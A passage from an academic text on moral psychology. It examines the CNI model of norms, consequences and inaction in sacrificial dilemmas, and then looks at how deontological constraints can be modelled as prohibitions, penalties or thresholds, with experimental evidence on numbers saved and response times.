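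The researchers based their dilemmas on real events. One scenario comes from the debate about bringing an American doctor with Ebola home from Liberia in 2014. You run a hospital in a developing country, and a foreign student who volunteers there has caught a rare, contagious virus. The scenario has four versions:

| Norm | Does acting do more good than harm? | What acting involves |
|---|---|---|
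| Forbids acting | Yes | Giving the student medication that will kill her, to stop a virus that is deadly to children and old people |
| Forbids acting | No | Giving her the same medication, to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| Requires acting | Yes | Taking her out of quarantine to save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps |
| Requires acting | No | Taking her out of quarantine to save her life, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus |

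The model works through three steps, like the branches of a tree:

1. With probability C, the person acts if acting does more good than harm, and otherwise doesn't.
2. If consequences don't settle the answer, then with probability N the person does what the norm says.
3. If the norm doesn't settle it either, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

Write r for the probability of reaching the last step and then acting:

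r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

The probabilities of acting in the four versions are then, in the same order,

p₁ = C + r

p₂ = r

p₃ = C + (1 − C)N + r

p₄ = (1 − C)N + r

The first version has the structure of a trolley case. The table compares two imaginary participants, one who is fairly sensitive to norms and one who ignores them but prefers inaction. For the first participant, r = 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, and for the second, r = 0.7 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.21.

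| Version | C = 0.3, N = 0.4, I = 0.5 | C = 0.3, N = 0, I = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids, acting pays | 51% | 51% |
| Norm forbids, acting doesn't pay | 21% | 21% |
| Norm requires, acting pays | 79% | 51% |
| Norm requires, acting doesn't pay | 49% | 21% |

Neither a trolley case nor process dissociation could tell these two participants apart. Process dissociation uses only the top two rows, from which it would calculate U = 0.30 and D = 0.70 for both. In the CNI model, D equals N + (1 − N)I, so it combines the influence of norms with a general preference for inaction. The bottom two rows distinguish the participants, because the one who cares about norms acts 28 percentage points more often when the norm requires action than when it forbids it, while the other acts equally often in both cases.

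One can also calculate C and N from the answers. C is p₁ − p₂, and N is (p₃ − p₁) / (1 − C). Because there are four percentages and only three unknowns, the model might not fit. It requires consequences to make the same difference whether the norm forbids or requires acting, so p₁ − p₂ must equal p₃ − p₄, apart from chance.

### Who scores high on norms and inaction

Gawronski and Ng review 67 studies with 16,532 participants and report the average correlations of several characteristics and conditions with each parameter. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

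| | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.16 |
| Agreement with instrumental harm | 0.06 (n.s.) | −0.44 | −0.13 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Being a woman rather than a man | 0.08 (n.s.) | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Saying what one would do, not what is acceptable | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.15 | 0.22 |

People with psychopathic traits are slightly less responsive to consequences than other people, so they accept more sacrifices mainly because they care less about norms. The same seems to be true of people who endorse instrumental harm on a questionnaire. The estimate of 0.50 for women is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.76.

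People who agree more with impartial beneficence have a weaker preference for inaction (−0.14) but, again, not a higher C. Gawronski and Ng take this as evidence against Kahane's claim that impartial concern is irrelevant to these dilemmas. The reply is weak because someone who cares about everyone equally should act more often when acting does good and less often when it does harm, and a general readiness to act doesn't show either pattern.

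The last row shows that people are less sensitive to norms, but more reluctant to act, when they say what they would do than when they judge what is acceptable. These differences partly cancel out in a trolley case, so an experimenter comparing studies could wrongly conclude that judging and deciding are the same.

In a Polish study of 702 people who also answered Switch and Footbridge, C predicted answers to Switch better than answers to Footbridge, while N predicted answers to Footbridge better. A general preference for inaction (I) predicted refusing to push but not refusing to throw the switch. Resistance in Footbridge therefore seems to involve both a norm and a reluctance to act. Since both cases require action, it is odd that a general reluctance to act would matter in only one. Poor measurement of I may explain this. When the same people retook the test a month later, their scores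 correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but at only 0.41 for I.

A preference for inaction might also explain some of the differences between countries. Two comparisons found a higher I parameter in Japan than in the United States. But Chinese students' I parameter was no higher than Americans', so a preference for inaction can't explain why people in both China and Japan often refused sacrifices on the Moral Machine website.

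The results for reflection fit poorly with the dual-process theory, which links careful thinking to counting lives. Reflection correlates with sensitivity to norms (N) at least as strongly as with sensitivity to consequences (C), though both correlations are weak. In three experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski (*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*), people who thought about reasons for their choice became more sensitive to norms, however long they took. Happy music, by contrast, made people less sensitive to norms. If happiness worked by reducing people's horror of causing harm, it should have lowered their general preference for inaction (I), because that horror gives no reason to act when a norm requires a rescue.

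N also predicts behaviour outside the dilemmas. In two studies, Americans guessed the results of 70 coin flips and reported how often they were right, so they could lie. Those with a higher N appeared to cheat less, both when they could win money for themselves and when the money went to charity. People with a higher C did not cheat more for charity, although simple utilitarian reasoning might have led them to.

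### Whether N measures a moral rule

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that a bias against action is not an alternative to deontology. The distinction between doing and allowing gives people a moral reason to treat actions more strictly than omissions, and so does the medical rule "first, do no harm". Someone who consistently follows that rule in cases where every action harms someone will seem merely to prefer inaction.

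In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) largely accept this criticism and admit that their labels could mislead readers. They reply that following norms both when they forbid action and when they require it is a different pattern from never acting, and that a theory of how people think should distinguish the two.

The CNI model is limited in what it can show about constraints. Someone who would never kill and would never go out of his way to rescue anyone refuses to act in all four versions of a dilemma, so the model gives him an N of 0 and an I of 1, even though he never breaks the constraint against killing. To reach an N of 1, he would have to take a student out of quarantine even if this spread a deadly virus, which few deontologists would recommend.

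Foot's ranking of duties produces yet another pattern. On her view one shouldn't kill the student in either of the first two versions, but should rescue her when the only risk is stomach cramps and not when it is many deaths:

| | Norm forbids, pays | Norm forbids, doesn't pay | Norm requires, pays | Norm requires, doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only consequences (C = 1) | act | don't act | act | don't act |
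| Only norms (N = 1) | don't act | don't act | act | act |
| Only inaction (N = 0, I = 1, C = 0) | don't act | don't act | don't act | don't act |
| Foot's ranking | don't act | don't act | act | don't act |

No values of C, N and I produce the bottom row, because consequences matter there only when the norm requires acting. If many participants reasoned like Foot, the model should fit badly, unless others deviated in the opposite direction. It usually fits adequately, so this pattern may be rare. Still, N measures something broader than a constraint. It measures how strongly people respond to the fate of the person immediately affected, whether the action would kill that person or save him. (The student's death from the medication is also a side effect, so N doesn't isolate a rule against using people.)

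### Whether participants read the dilemmas as intended

Baron and Goodwin also doubt that one can swap action and inaction without changing anything else. In another scenario, you are a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs. To create a version where the norm requires acting, the researchers have you stop another surgeon from doing so. But the norm against killing a patient is stronger than the norm in favour of stopping a colleague. Interfering may also undermine the chain of command or provoke retaliation, and the colleague may know something you don't.

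Baron and Goodwin asked participants which option in each dilemma had the better consequences and which option a moral rule favoured. Many disagreed with the classification that the model relies on. In one scenario, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless someone approves a ransom, which they would spend on weapons. Under the model, approving the ransom is what the norm requires, but one could reasonably think that a rule forbids paying kidnappers.

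Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model describes patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. N measures whether answers change when an action prevents harm instead of causing it, so participants don't need to have a rule in mind. In a later analysis of the individual scenarios, answers changed as expected in all but the one about the ransom. The researchers recommended dropping that scenario, which left 11 with four versions each.

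The reply defends the model as a description of people's answers, but it weakens any conclusion about their motives. If someone refuses to stop the other surgeon because he expects trouble at the hospital, he is thinking about consequences, but the model may count his answer as insensitivity to norms. A high N therefore rules out only a uniform preference for inaction and, like a refusal to push, doesn't prove that someone accepts a moral rule.

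One alternative is to ask people how they reached their decision. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, developed a short questionnaire to do this. They found that how much people say they relied on rules is largely independent of how much they say they weighed costs and benefits, which supports measuring the two separately. But as the experiments on means and side effects showed, people often can't explain their own judgments, so their reports can't establish what caused those judgments.

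### Answers that go against both norms and consequences

In their 2021 response, Baron and Goodwin point out that the model depends on people giving what they call "perverse" answers. These are refusals to act when norms and consequences both favour acting, and decisions to act when both oppose it.

The probability of acting when both consequences and norms oppose it is (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I), and the probability of refusing when both favour it is (1 − C)(1 − N)I. When the model fits, the preference for inaction, I, is therefore the share of refusals among these perverse answers. If a participant gives no such answers, the model can't estimate his preference for inaction, and if he gives only a few, the estimate will be unreliable.

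Answers that go against both norms and consequences are surprisingly common in one Chinese study of 139 people, some of whom the researchers had selected for internet addiction. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports C = 0.12, N = 0.25 and I = 0.45. With these values, the model predicts that people will act in 36% of the cases where norms and consequences both oppose it. In the hospital scenario, that would mean killing the student to spare other people stomach cramps. The model also predicts that people will refuse to act in 30% of the cases where both favour it. Some participants may think this way, but it seems more likely that many misread the cases, answered carelessly or disagreed about the consequences.

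Baron and Goodwin suggest that psychopathy might affect how people interpret ambiguous cases rather than how much they care about norms. Gawronski and Ng accept the statistical problem but dislike the word "perverse" because it makes researchers the judges of participants' morals. They note that a strong reluctance to act, or indifference to morality, could produce "perverse" answers without any misunderstanding.

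### The order of the steps

The model places consequences before norms, but the reverse order would fit the data equally well with different parameter values. For the imaginary participant with C = 0.3 and N = 0.4, putting norms first gives N = 0.79 − 0.51 = 0.28 and C = 0.30/0.72, or about 0.42, from the same answers. Which parameter is larger depends on the order, so it makes little sense to ask whether norms or consequences matter more to him.

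The order can also affect comparisons between groups. Suppose a second group has the same C of 0.3 but an N of 0.1. With norms first, its C would be about 0.32 and the first group's about 0.42, although the two are equal in the original order.

Baron and Goodwin reported reanalyses in which the order of consequences and norms in the model changed the findings. Gawronski and colleagues replied that the reanalyses had used a different model, and that every result in the 2017 paper held up when they put norms before consequences. That supports those results, but others could still depend on the order. The finding on psychopathy looks fairly safe, because putting consequences first tends to make people with a low N look more sensitive to consequences, and people with psychopathic traits still look less sensitive.

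Liu and Liao's CAN algorithm avoids choosing an order. It measures sensitivity to consequences by how much more often people act when acting pays, sensitivity to norms by how much more often they act when a norm requires it, and action preference by how often they act overall. For the participant above, these are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.50. The three scores often correlate strongly with one another, so a researcher has to control for two of them when studying the third. Gawronski and Ng report that the two methods almost always lead to the same conclusions. (A value function could instead use a fixed intervention penalty, like the swerve term in models of the Moral Machine data, which also needs no order.)

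Both methods still assume that norms against acting and norms in favour of it have equal force. Niels Skovgaard-Olsen and Karl Christoph Klauer tested this by letting participants skip dilemmas, which provided enough information to estimate the strength of each kind of norm separately. They found that norms requiring action had more influence than norms against it, the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin would expect. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option distorted the answers, since 74% of skips were on dilemmas where norms and consequences conflicted. They may be right, but their objection leaves the assumption untested in the original task.

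### Cognitive load when inaction saves the five

Distracting tasks are a good test of whether separating action from outcomes makes the evidence clearer, and so far the separation hasn't done so. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U, but in two experiments in the 2017 paper it raised I and did not change C or N. The confound in process dissociation doesn't explain the disagreement, because if the CNI equations are correct, U equals C, and a stronger preference for inaction should have raised D rather than lowered U.

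In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025) used a simpler design. They gave university students four dilemmas in which one death would save five people. Each dilemma had two versions. In the action version of the trolley case, the student decides whether to divert the trolley. In the omission version, a friend is about to divert it and the student decides whether to stop him, so the five survive if the student does nothing. While deciding, half of the students had to remember a complicated pattern of dots and the other half an easy one.

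The table gives the share of sacrificial choices among the 97 students in the analysis.

| | Easy pattern | Complicated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the five requires acting | 57% | 71% |
| Saving the five requires doing nothing | 75% | 70% |

Only the difference in the top row was significant. Under low load, students refused to act in 43% of the action cases and 75% of the omission cases, or 59% on average. Under high load, the average was about 50%, so the preference for inaction disappeared. The dual-process theory predicts fewer sacrifices under load, and the 2017 experiments would suggest a stronger preference for inaction, but Zheng and colleagues found the opposite of both. They propose that people need time and attention to think about their responsibility for a harmful action, and that the harder task interrupts that thinking.

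Baron and Goodwin's objection applies here too, because stopping the friend means overpowering him, which adds a conflict with another person to the omission version. Every case also offered a sacrifice that would save more people, so the experiment couldn't test whether load changed sensitivity to outcomes.

A second experiment makes the explanation less convincing. Among 98 students given cases in which the victims included members of their own family, high load raised sacrificial choices from 34% to 50%, and the increase was about the same whether or not the sacrifice required acting. If load only stopped people from worrying about their responsibility for acting, it should have made little difference when they only had to let someone else act. Zheng and colleagues attribute this result to an intuition in favour of the group, which people supposedly rely on more under high load. That is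 possible, but they then need a different explanation for each experiment.

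## Whether the constraint is a prohibition or a price when more lives are saved

The constraint against killing a bystander could be a prohibition, which holds however many lives the killing would save, or a price, which means the killing is permissible if it saves enough lives. Philosophers disagree about which it is, and a modeller has to choose between them before fitting a model. Most experiments so far have asked people whether they would kill one person to save about five, so they can't show whether those who refused would have agreed if more lives were at stake.

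### Four ways to write the constraint

Suppose you can save n people by killing one. If each life is worth one unit, killing him gives n − 1 more units than doing nothing. One can add the constraint in at least four ways:

- An absolute bar removes the option or gives it a value of minus infinity, so the probability of acting is zero for every n.
- A fixed penalty subtracts a constant if the act kills anyone at all. With a penalty of 6, the value difference is d = n − 1 − 6.
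- A penalty per victim subtracts 6 for each person killed. If the act kills k people, d = n − k − 6k.
- A threshold keeps the bar in place until n reaches some number, say seven, and then lifts it, which leaves d = n − 1.

With the fixed penalty, d is −2 when n = 5, and the softmax rule predicts that 12% of people will act. When n = 7, d is zero and the prediction rises to half. A penalty per victim gives the same figures because only one person is killed. If two people are killed to save ten, d is 10 − 2 − 6 = +2 with the fixed penalty but 10 − 2 − 12 = −4 with the penalty per victim.

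| | Kill 1 to save 5 | Kill 1 to save 7 | Kill 1 to save 10 | Kill 2 to save 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute bar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed penalty of 6 | 12% | 50% | 95% | 88% |
| Penalty of 6 per victim | 12% | 50% | 95% | 2% |
| Bar that lifts at 7 saved | 0% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The fixed penalty has the odd consequence that someone who would usually refuse to kill one person to save five, and would refuse again the next day, would usually agree to kill two to save ten in a single act. This makes little sense if the constraint protects each person separately. It makes more sense if the penalty is for intervening at all and so applies only once, like the swerve penalty in models of the Moral Machine data.

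Friedrich (2025), in *The geometry of moral decision making*, describes both a bar and a price mathematically. In the strict version, a deontologist chooses from a set of permitted actions, while a utilitarian takes the best action of all, permitted or not. In the softer version, deontology is a term that pulls choices back towards what the norm recommends. Let q be the probability of acting if only the norm mattered, and β the strength of the influence of utility. The standard solution to this type of problem is

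log-odds of acting = β × (difference in utility) + ln(q / (1 − q))

If q is 0.25%, the last term is about −6, the same as the fixed penalty. The penalty grows as q shrinks and becomes infinite at q = 0. An absolute prohibition is therefore the limit of a growing penalty, but unlike any finite penalty, it can't be offset by saving more lives.

Threshold deontology is the view that constraints hold until respecting them would be catastrophic. It appeals to people who wouldn't kill one person to save five but can't believe they should let a million die. An obvious objection is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. In 2000, the American legal philosopher Larry Alexander also objected that if the threshold is 1,000 and only 999 people are in danger, it seems one could push another person into danger and then kill an innocent bystander to save all 1,000.

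Treating the constraint as a price avoids this sudden change. If people chose without noise, a penalty of 6 would also produce a cut-off, since they would act whenever n was above seven. But on the price view, the sixth life already counts in favour of acting, and the penalty still counts against the killing when n is 500. On the threshold view in the list, extra lives make no difference below the threshold, and the constraint no longer matters above it.

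### Killing one to prevent five killings

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of constraints as limits on action rather than goals. He contrasted them with a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people would aim to minimise total rights violations. He justified the constraints by arguing that people lead separate lives, and that there is no larger social being that gains when one of them is sacrificed for the rest. He declined to say whether the constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

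If killing is so bad, it is puzzling why you shouldn't kill one person to stop murderers from killing five. Suppose a value function assigns −1 to each death and a further −6 to each killing, whoever does it. If you kill the one, the total is −7. If you refuse, the murderers kill five people and the total is −35, so killing the one is better by 28. If a runaway trolley threatens the five instead, the total for refusing is −5, so killing the one is worse by 2. A general penalty on killings therefore counts against killing in the trolley case but strongly favours it when murderers threaten the five.

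We can try to avoid this by penalising only the agent's own killings. The five deaths then count −5 again, whether a trolley or a murderer causes them. But under this penalty, Thomson's surgeon, who poisoned his five patients, should still cut up the healthy visitor, since he would then have killed one person instead of five. To rule out the operation, the penalty must apply to what the agent does *now*. The table gives the value difference in favour of killing the one.

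| The penalty applies to | A trolley threatens the five | Murderers threaten the five | You poisoned the five yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every killing | −2 | +28 | +28 |
| Your killings at any time | −2 | −2 | +28 |
| Your killings now | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The last row gives the deontologist's verdicts, but it doesn't explain why a person should care so much about his own present killings. This concern can look like a wish to avoid personal guilt. Kamm instead explains the constraint as an expression of the victim's status. If it were permissible to kill someone to prevent five killings, everybody would have the status of someone who may be killed for that purpose. The murderers violate the five, but they don't make it permissible to kill them. Critics answer that a morality could equally express people's importance by requiring others to save them. This reply has some force, because the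 five might reasonably prefer survival to a higher status.

### Turning the constraint into a bad outcome

Rewriting a constraint as a penalty is an example of what philosophers call consequentializing, which means taking a theory that seems to oppose consequentialism and finding a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to count whatever features of an act the theory treats as morally relevant as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the theory forbids it absolutely, the broken promise gets a "lexically prior negative weight", which means that broken promises determine how outcomes rank and everything else only breaks ties. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes a similar treatment of an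 absolute rule against lying, in which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* discusses a milder version of Nozick's puzzle. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. According to common sense, he shouldn't, although two broken promises are worse than one. Consequentializers such as the philosopher Douglas Portmore therefore let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is ranking them. Abe is specially responsible for his own promises, so he should rank the outcome in which he keeps his promise above the one in which the other two keep theirs. A bystander has no such responsibility and may rank them the other way round.

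The same device can represent acts that are permissible but not required. Some consequentializers use two rankings and hold that an act is permissible unless some alternative ranks higher on both. Suppose one ranking counts only lives and the other also subtracts the penalty of 6. When n = 5, killing the one ranks higher on the first and lower on the second, so the agent may do either. When n is above seven, killing ranks higher on both and is obligatory. The result for n = 5 matches Thomson's early view that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley but doesn't have to, though only because the penalty happens to be large enough.

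Brown asks whether *every* moral theory can be restated as a form of consequentialism. If so, consequentialism is empty, because "maximise the good" would mean no more than "do what is right". He makes the restatement as easy as he can by letting "the good" mean whatever people ought to maximise and requiring only that the verdicts match. Even so, he finds three conditions that a consequentialist theory must meet, which he calls agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance. A theory fails the second, for example, if it allows situations in which everything an agent could do is wrong.

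Agent neutrality matters most for Nozick's puzzle. If you and the bystander must rank the same two outcomes in opposite ways, there is no single good that both of you ought to maximise, so the constraint is not consequentialist on Brown's definition. Defenders of Portmore's view can reply that this is a dispute about a word, and that a view on which agents should always bring about the outcome they ought to rank highest is close enough. The objection that such rankings are gimmicky is harder to answer, because a ranking built to match the verdicts "do not kill" and "do not lie" can hardly explain why killing and lying are wrong.

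Choice modellers aim only to match people's verdicts, so a penalty for killing that fits those verdicts well is no evidence that people weigh killing against the lives saved. They may believe they are following a rule, and the formula would fit just as well.

### Absolute bars and small risks

In trolley cases, the one person is certain to die if the agent acts. In ordinary life, people act with some small chance of killing someone whenever they drive a car. If killing carries an infinite penalty, even a one-in-a-million chance of killing has an infinite expected penalty, so an absolutist who reasons this way could never drive five dying passengers to hospital. A lexical ranking has almost the same problem, because the slightest difference in the risk of killing would decide the choice, and the number of lives saved would count only when the risks were exactly equal.

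In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith developed this into a dilemma for absolutists. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop him only by shooting him. Shooting him is a justified defence of the ten if he means to kill them, but the absolutist forbids it if he is innocent. You aren't sure whether he is innocent. Forbidding the shot whenever there is any chance of his innocence would be far too strict, and forbidding it only when his innocence is certain would be far too lax, so the absolutist seems to need a cut-off probability in between.

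Suppose that shooting is permissible if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 5%. Now there are two skiers on two slopes, each threatening a different group of ten, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² = 7.84%

so you may not shoot both. The absolutist permits each shot and forbids the pair.

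A finite penalty for killing an innocent person avoids this conflict. If the penalty is 6, shooting one skier is worth 10 − 1 − 0.04 × 6 = 8.76, and shooting both is worth twice as much. Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in 2008 that a deontologist should consider each potential victim separately, because the constraint comes from each person's claim against you. Neither skier faces more than a 4% chance of a wrongful death, so you may shoot both. This view removes the contradiction and fits Nozick's idea that people are separate. It also means that you could shoot a million such skiers, about 40,000 of them innocent, and the total would not count against doing so.

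### What happens when the numbers change

The obvious way to test whether people treat the constraint as a price is to vary n, but a few experiments that seem relevant don't involve killing. Harvard Gazette's *What's right for me?* (2010) reports a brain-imaging study in which Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene asked 34 people to choose between saving one life for certain and taking a chance on saving several, varying the number of lives and the odds. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the "expected moral value" of the uncertain option, which is the number of lives multiplied by the chance of saving them (four lives for a 50% chance of saving eight). This suggests that people can weigh numbers and risks when lives are at stake. But leaving one person to die in order to rescue others doesn't violate a constraint against killing, so the study doesn't show how much the number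 of lives matters when such a constraint applies.

*Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (Trémolière and Bonnefon, 2014) varied the number of people saved by a killing. In one experiment, participants answered under high or low mental load, and in two others, at their own pace or under time pressure. When killing one person saved very many, such as 500, accepting the sacrifice no longer took mental effort. A finite penalty on killing explains this easily, since a net gain of 499 lives far exceeds a penalty of, say, 6. An absolute prohibition has a harder time explaining it. But the result is less informative than it looks, because later and larger studies have mostly failed to find that accepting a sacrifice takes special effort even when killing one person saves only five.

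The effect a modeller should expect n to have also depends on how people value groups. Engelmann and Waldmann's *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects* describes a theory that Dale Cohen and Minjung Ahn proposed in 2016. Cohen and Ahn asked people how much they personally valued various items and groups, then used these values to predict which of two options they would save when saving one meant destroying the other. The predictions worked well without a separate term for a constraint. But the number of items in a group had a fairly small effect on the group's value.

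This makes penalties difficult to interpret. Suppose that n lives are worth only √n units. Saving five is then worth about 2.2, and a penalty of 3.2 gives d = −2, so the same 12% act. The two models predict the same share at n = 5 but different shares at other values of n. With lives at full value, half of the people act at n = 7, but with square roots, half act only when n reaches about 18. A researcher who has asked only about saving five can't tell a strong constraint from weak concern for the number of lives saved.

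Engelmann and Waldmann's own experiment shows how weak this interest can be. They had 432 people read about someone whose action kills ten people, animals or plants as a side effect and benefits 1, 5, 20 or 100 others. In one story, a prime minister redirects a river to a village dying of thirst, which leaves another village without water. The more individuals benefited, the more justified people found the action. But when the action saved lives, the only significant differences were between saving one and saving 20 or 100. Going from 20 to 100 made no detectable difference, although it raised the number saved per death from two to ten. With about 18 people in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

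The kind of benefit had a much larger effect. People thought the action far more justified when it saved individuals from death than when it improved the lives of individuals who were already fine. Their ratings of the agent's responsibility for the ten deaths didn't depend on how many benefited. This roughly fits the price view, on which the harm still counts against an act that is justified overall. But it is weak evidence for that view, because people can hold someone responsible for deaths without thinking that she did wrong.

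In *Taboo trade-off aversion* (2018), Caspar Chorus and colleagues asked people to judge transport policies that exchanged things such as taxes and travel time for road deaths and injuries. The usual model in this field adds up the weighted attributes of each policy. Chorus and colleagues also subtracted a penalty whenever a policy made a taboo trade-off, such as accepting more deaths in return for lower taxes, and estimated it to be sizeable. The penalty was the same for any such exchange, so it works like the fixed penalty of 6. A person who objects to the exchange itself can still accept it if the benefits are large enough.

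The penalty for taboo trade-offs may not carry over to trolley cases. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one such as money, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other. Killing one person to save five is a tragic trade-off. People are often outraged that anyone would even consider selling lives for money, but few are outraged when someone deliberates over whether to divert the trolley.

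### How long people take to decide

Response times can help because they contain information about how strongly someone prefers the option they chose. Sequential sampling models explain choices and response times together. In the most common one, the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift is the average speed at which the evidence moves toward a boundary.

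Let the evidence start midway between the boundaries, at a distance b from each, with drift v and one unit of noise variance per unit of time. The probability of acting is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

If the drift is proportional to the value difference, with v = d/(2b), this is the softmax rule. The model also gives the average decision time, as a fraction of the time when the options are equally good:

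relative time = (2/d) × tanh(d/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from −1 to 1. With the fixed penalty of 6, people should take longest when n = 7. At n = 5 they need only 76% of that time, at n = 10 about 60%, and at n = 27 a tenth. (Reading the question and pressing a key would add the same amount to each.)

If the constraint is an absolute bar and people don't consider the lives saved, the time they take to refuse shouldn't depend on n. A threshold is harder to distinguish from a price, because people also take longer to tell which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. Someone comparing n with a threshold of seven might well slow down at six and eight.

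Cohen and Ahn found that people chose faster when the personal values were further apart, as expected if the constraint is a price. Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues (2026), in *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation*, found something similar for judgments of wrongness. Participants saw two pictures and said which showed the more serious moral violation or, in other trials, which covered more of the background. Of the four drift-diffusion models compared, the same one fitted both tasks best. It had fixed boundaries and a drift that slowed as the two pictures became more alike on the relevant scale. Brain activity differed between the tasks, and in some areas it changed in opposite directions.

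The result shows that a drift-diffusion model can describe moral comparisons. But the experiment involved no choices about sacrificing anyone, and someone who believes killing is absolutely prohibited could still need time to decide whether a theft is worse than an assault.

### One price or many thresholds

Even a perfect curve of sacrifices against n wouldn't settle the matter if each point were an average over many people. Imagine a population in which nobody has a price. Each person has a fixed threshold, refuses below it and acts at or above it, without any noise. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) centred on seven with a scale of one, the share of people who act is

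P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − 7)))

which is exactly what the fixed penalty of 6 predicts. No amount of pooled data could tell the two accounts apart.

Asking the same people several times could show whether acceptance rises gradually with the number of lives saved, n, because individual choices are noisy or because people have different fixed thresholds. If everyone is indifferent at n = 7 and chooses with softmax noise, a person who answers that case twice will give different answers half of the time, and the chance that he accepts at six but refuses at eight is about 7%. With fixed thresholds, neither would happen. Testing very large values of n would also help show whether some people treat the constraint as absolute. If 20% of people would refuse however many lives were saved, acceptance levels off at 80%.

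Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, collected this kind of individual data. They told 1,745 people about a war that country A is certain to win. Bombing country B's civilians would make B surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In each of 21 versions, participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice. Each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers, and in 15 versions participants could sacrifice some of the civilians rather than all or none. Everyone answered the 21 versions twice, once with unwilling civilians and conscripted soldiers, and once with either civilians who supported the war or soldiers who had volunteered.

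| | Civilians supported the war | Neither side willing | Soldiers volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised at least once | 57% | 64% | 47% |
| Switched between none and all | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Always sacrificed all the civilians | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| Always sacrificed none | 9% | 14% | 36% |

Some of the 14% who never sacrificed a civilian were probably not absolutists. The share who always refused rose to 36% when the soldiers had volunteered, though a bar on bombing innocent civilians shouldn't depend on whether they had. Many of the people who always refused in that condition must have thought that saving volunteers didn't justify killing civilians. And since nobody could save more than seven soldiers per civilian, a person who required eight would have given the same answers as an absolutist.

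Simple penalties also fail to explain the compromises. Suppose that each civilian death counts as a loss of 1 + 6 units and each soldier saved as a gain of 1. It is then best to sacrifice all the civilians if each death saves more than seven soldiers, and none if it saves fewer. A fixed penalty also leads to all or none, because it applies only once and every further sacrifice is a gain. Within the range of the experiment, only the small group who switched between the extremes followed this pattern. To explain the compromises, the penalty for each civilian has to rise as more of them die.

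Guzmán and colleagues fitted a function with this property to the average answers. One of its parameters, α, is the weight on civilians' lives, and another, σ, measures how strongly people respond to the exchange rate. If r is the number of soldiers saved per civilian, the best fraction f of civilians to sacrifice satisfies

f / (1 − f) = ((1 − α)/α) × r^(σ − 1)

When neither side was willing, α was 0.61 and σ was about 2, so the formula gives an f of 56% at r = 2 and 76% at r = 5. When the soldiers had volunteered, α was 0.80, and f at r = 2 falls to 32%.

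Because these averages may not describe any individual, Guzmán and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers were consistent. They counted how often a person's choices implied both that one solution was better than another and that it was not. People who answer at random contradict themselves in this way about 61 times across 21 versions. When neither side was willing, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves. Anyone who always chose the same extreme would pass the test automatically, but more than half of the other participants were also perfectly consistent.

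Guzmán and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea, which Cushman and Greene had put forward as speculation, that the emotional response to killing acts as a prohibition that can't be weighed against anything else. If it did, people should compromise only by mistake, but those who compromised did so in 58% of the versions that allowed it. (Greene later replied that the dual-process theory is compatible with compromise.) The consistency test is limited because someone who always picks the middle option, out of politeness or boredom, also passes it, apart from rounding. Not everyone can have done that, since people on average sacrificed more civilians when each death saved more soldiers. But a scale with a middle option probably encourages people to choose it, and the trolley problem offers no such option.

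Another explanation for individual differences is that people care about how badly the worst-off person fares. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, had 68 people in South Korea choose whether one person would undergo a painful cold test for longer or three to four people would each undergo it for a shorter time. On average, participants chose the group in 59% of trials, although this caused more pain in total. The researchers fitted two numbers to each person's choices, a weight on the worst-off person's pain as opposed to the total and a threshold for how much extra pain one person may reasonably bear.

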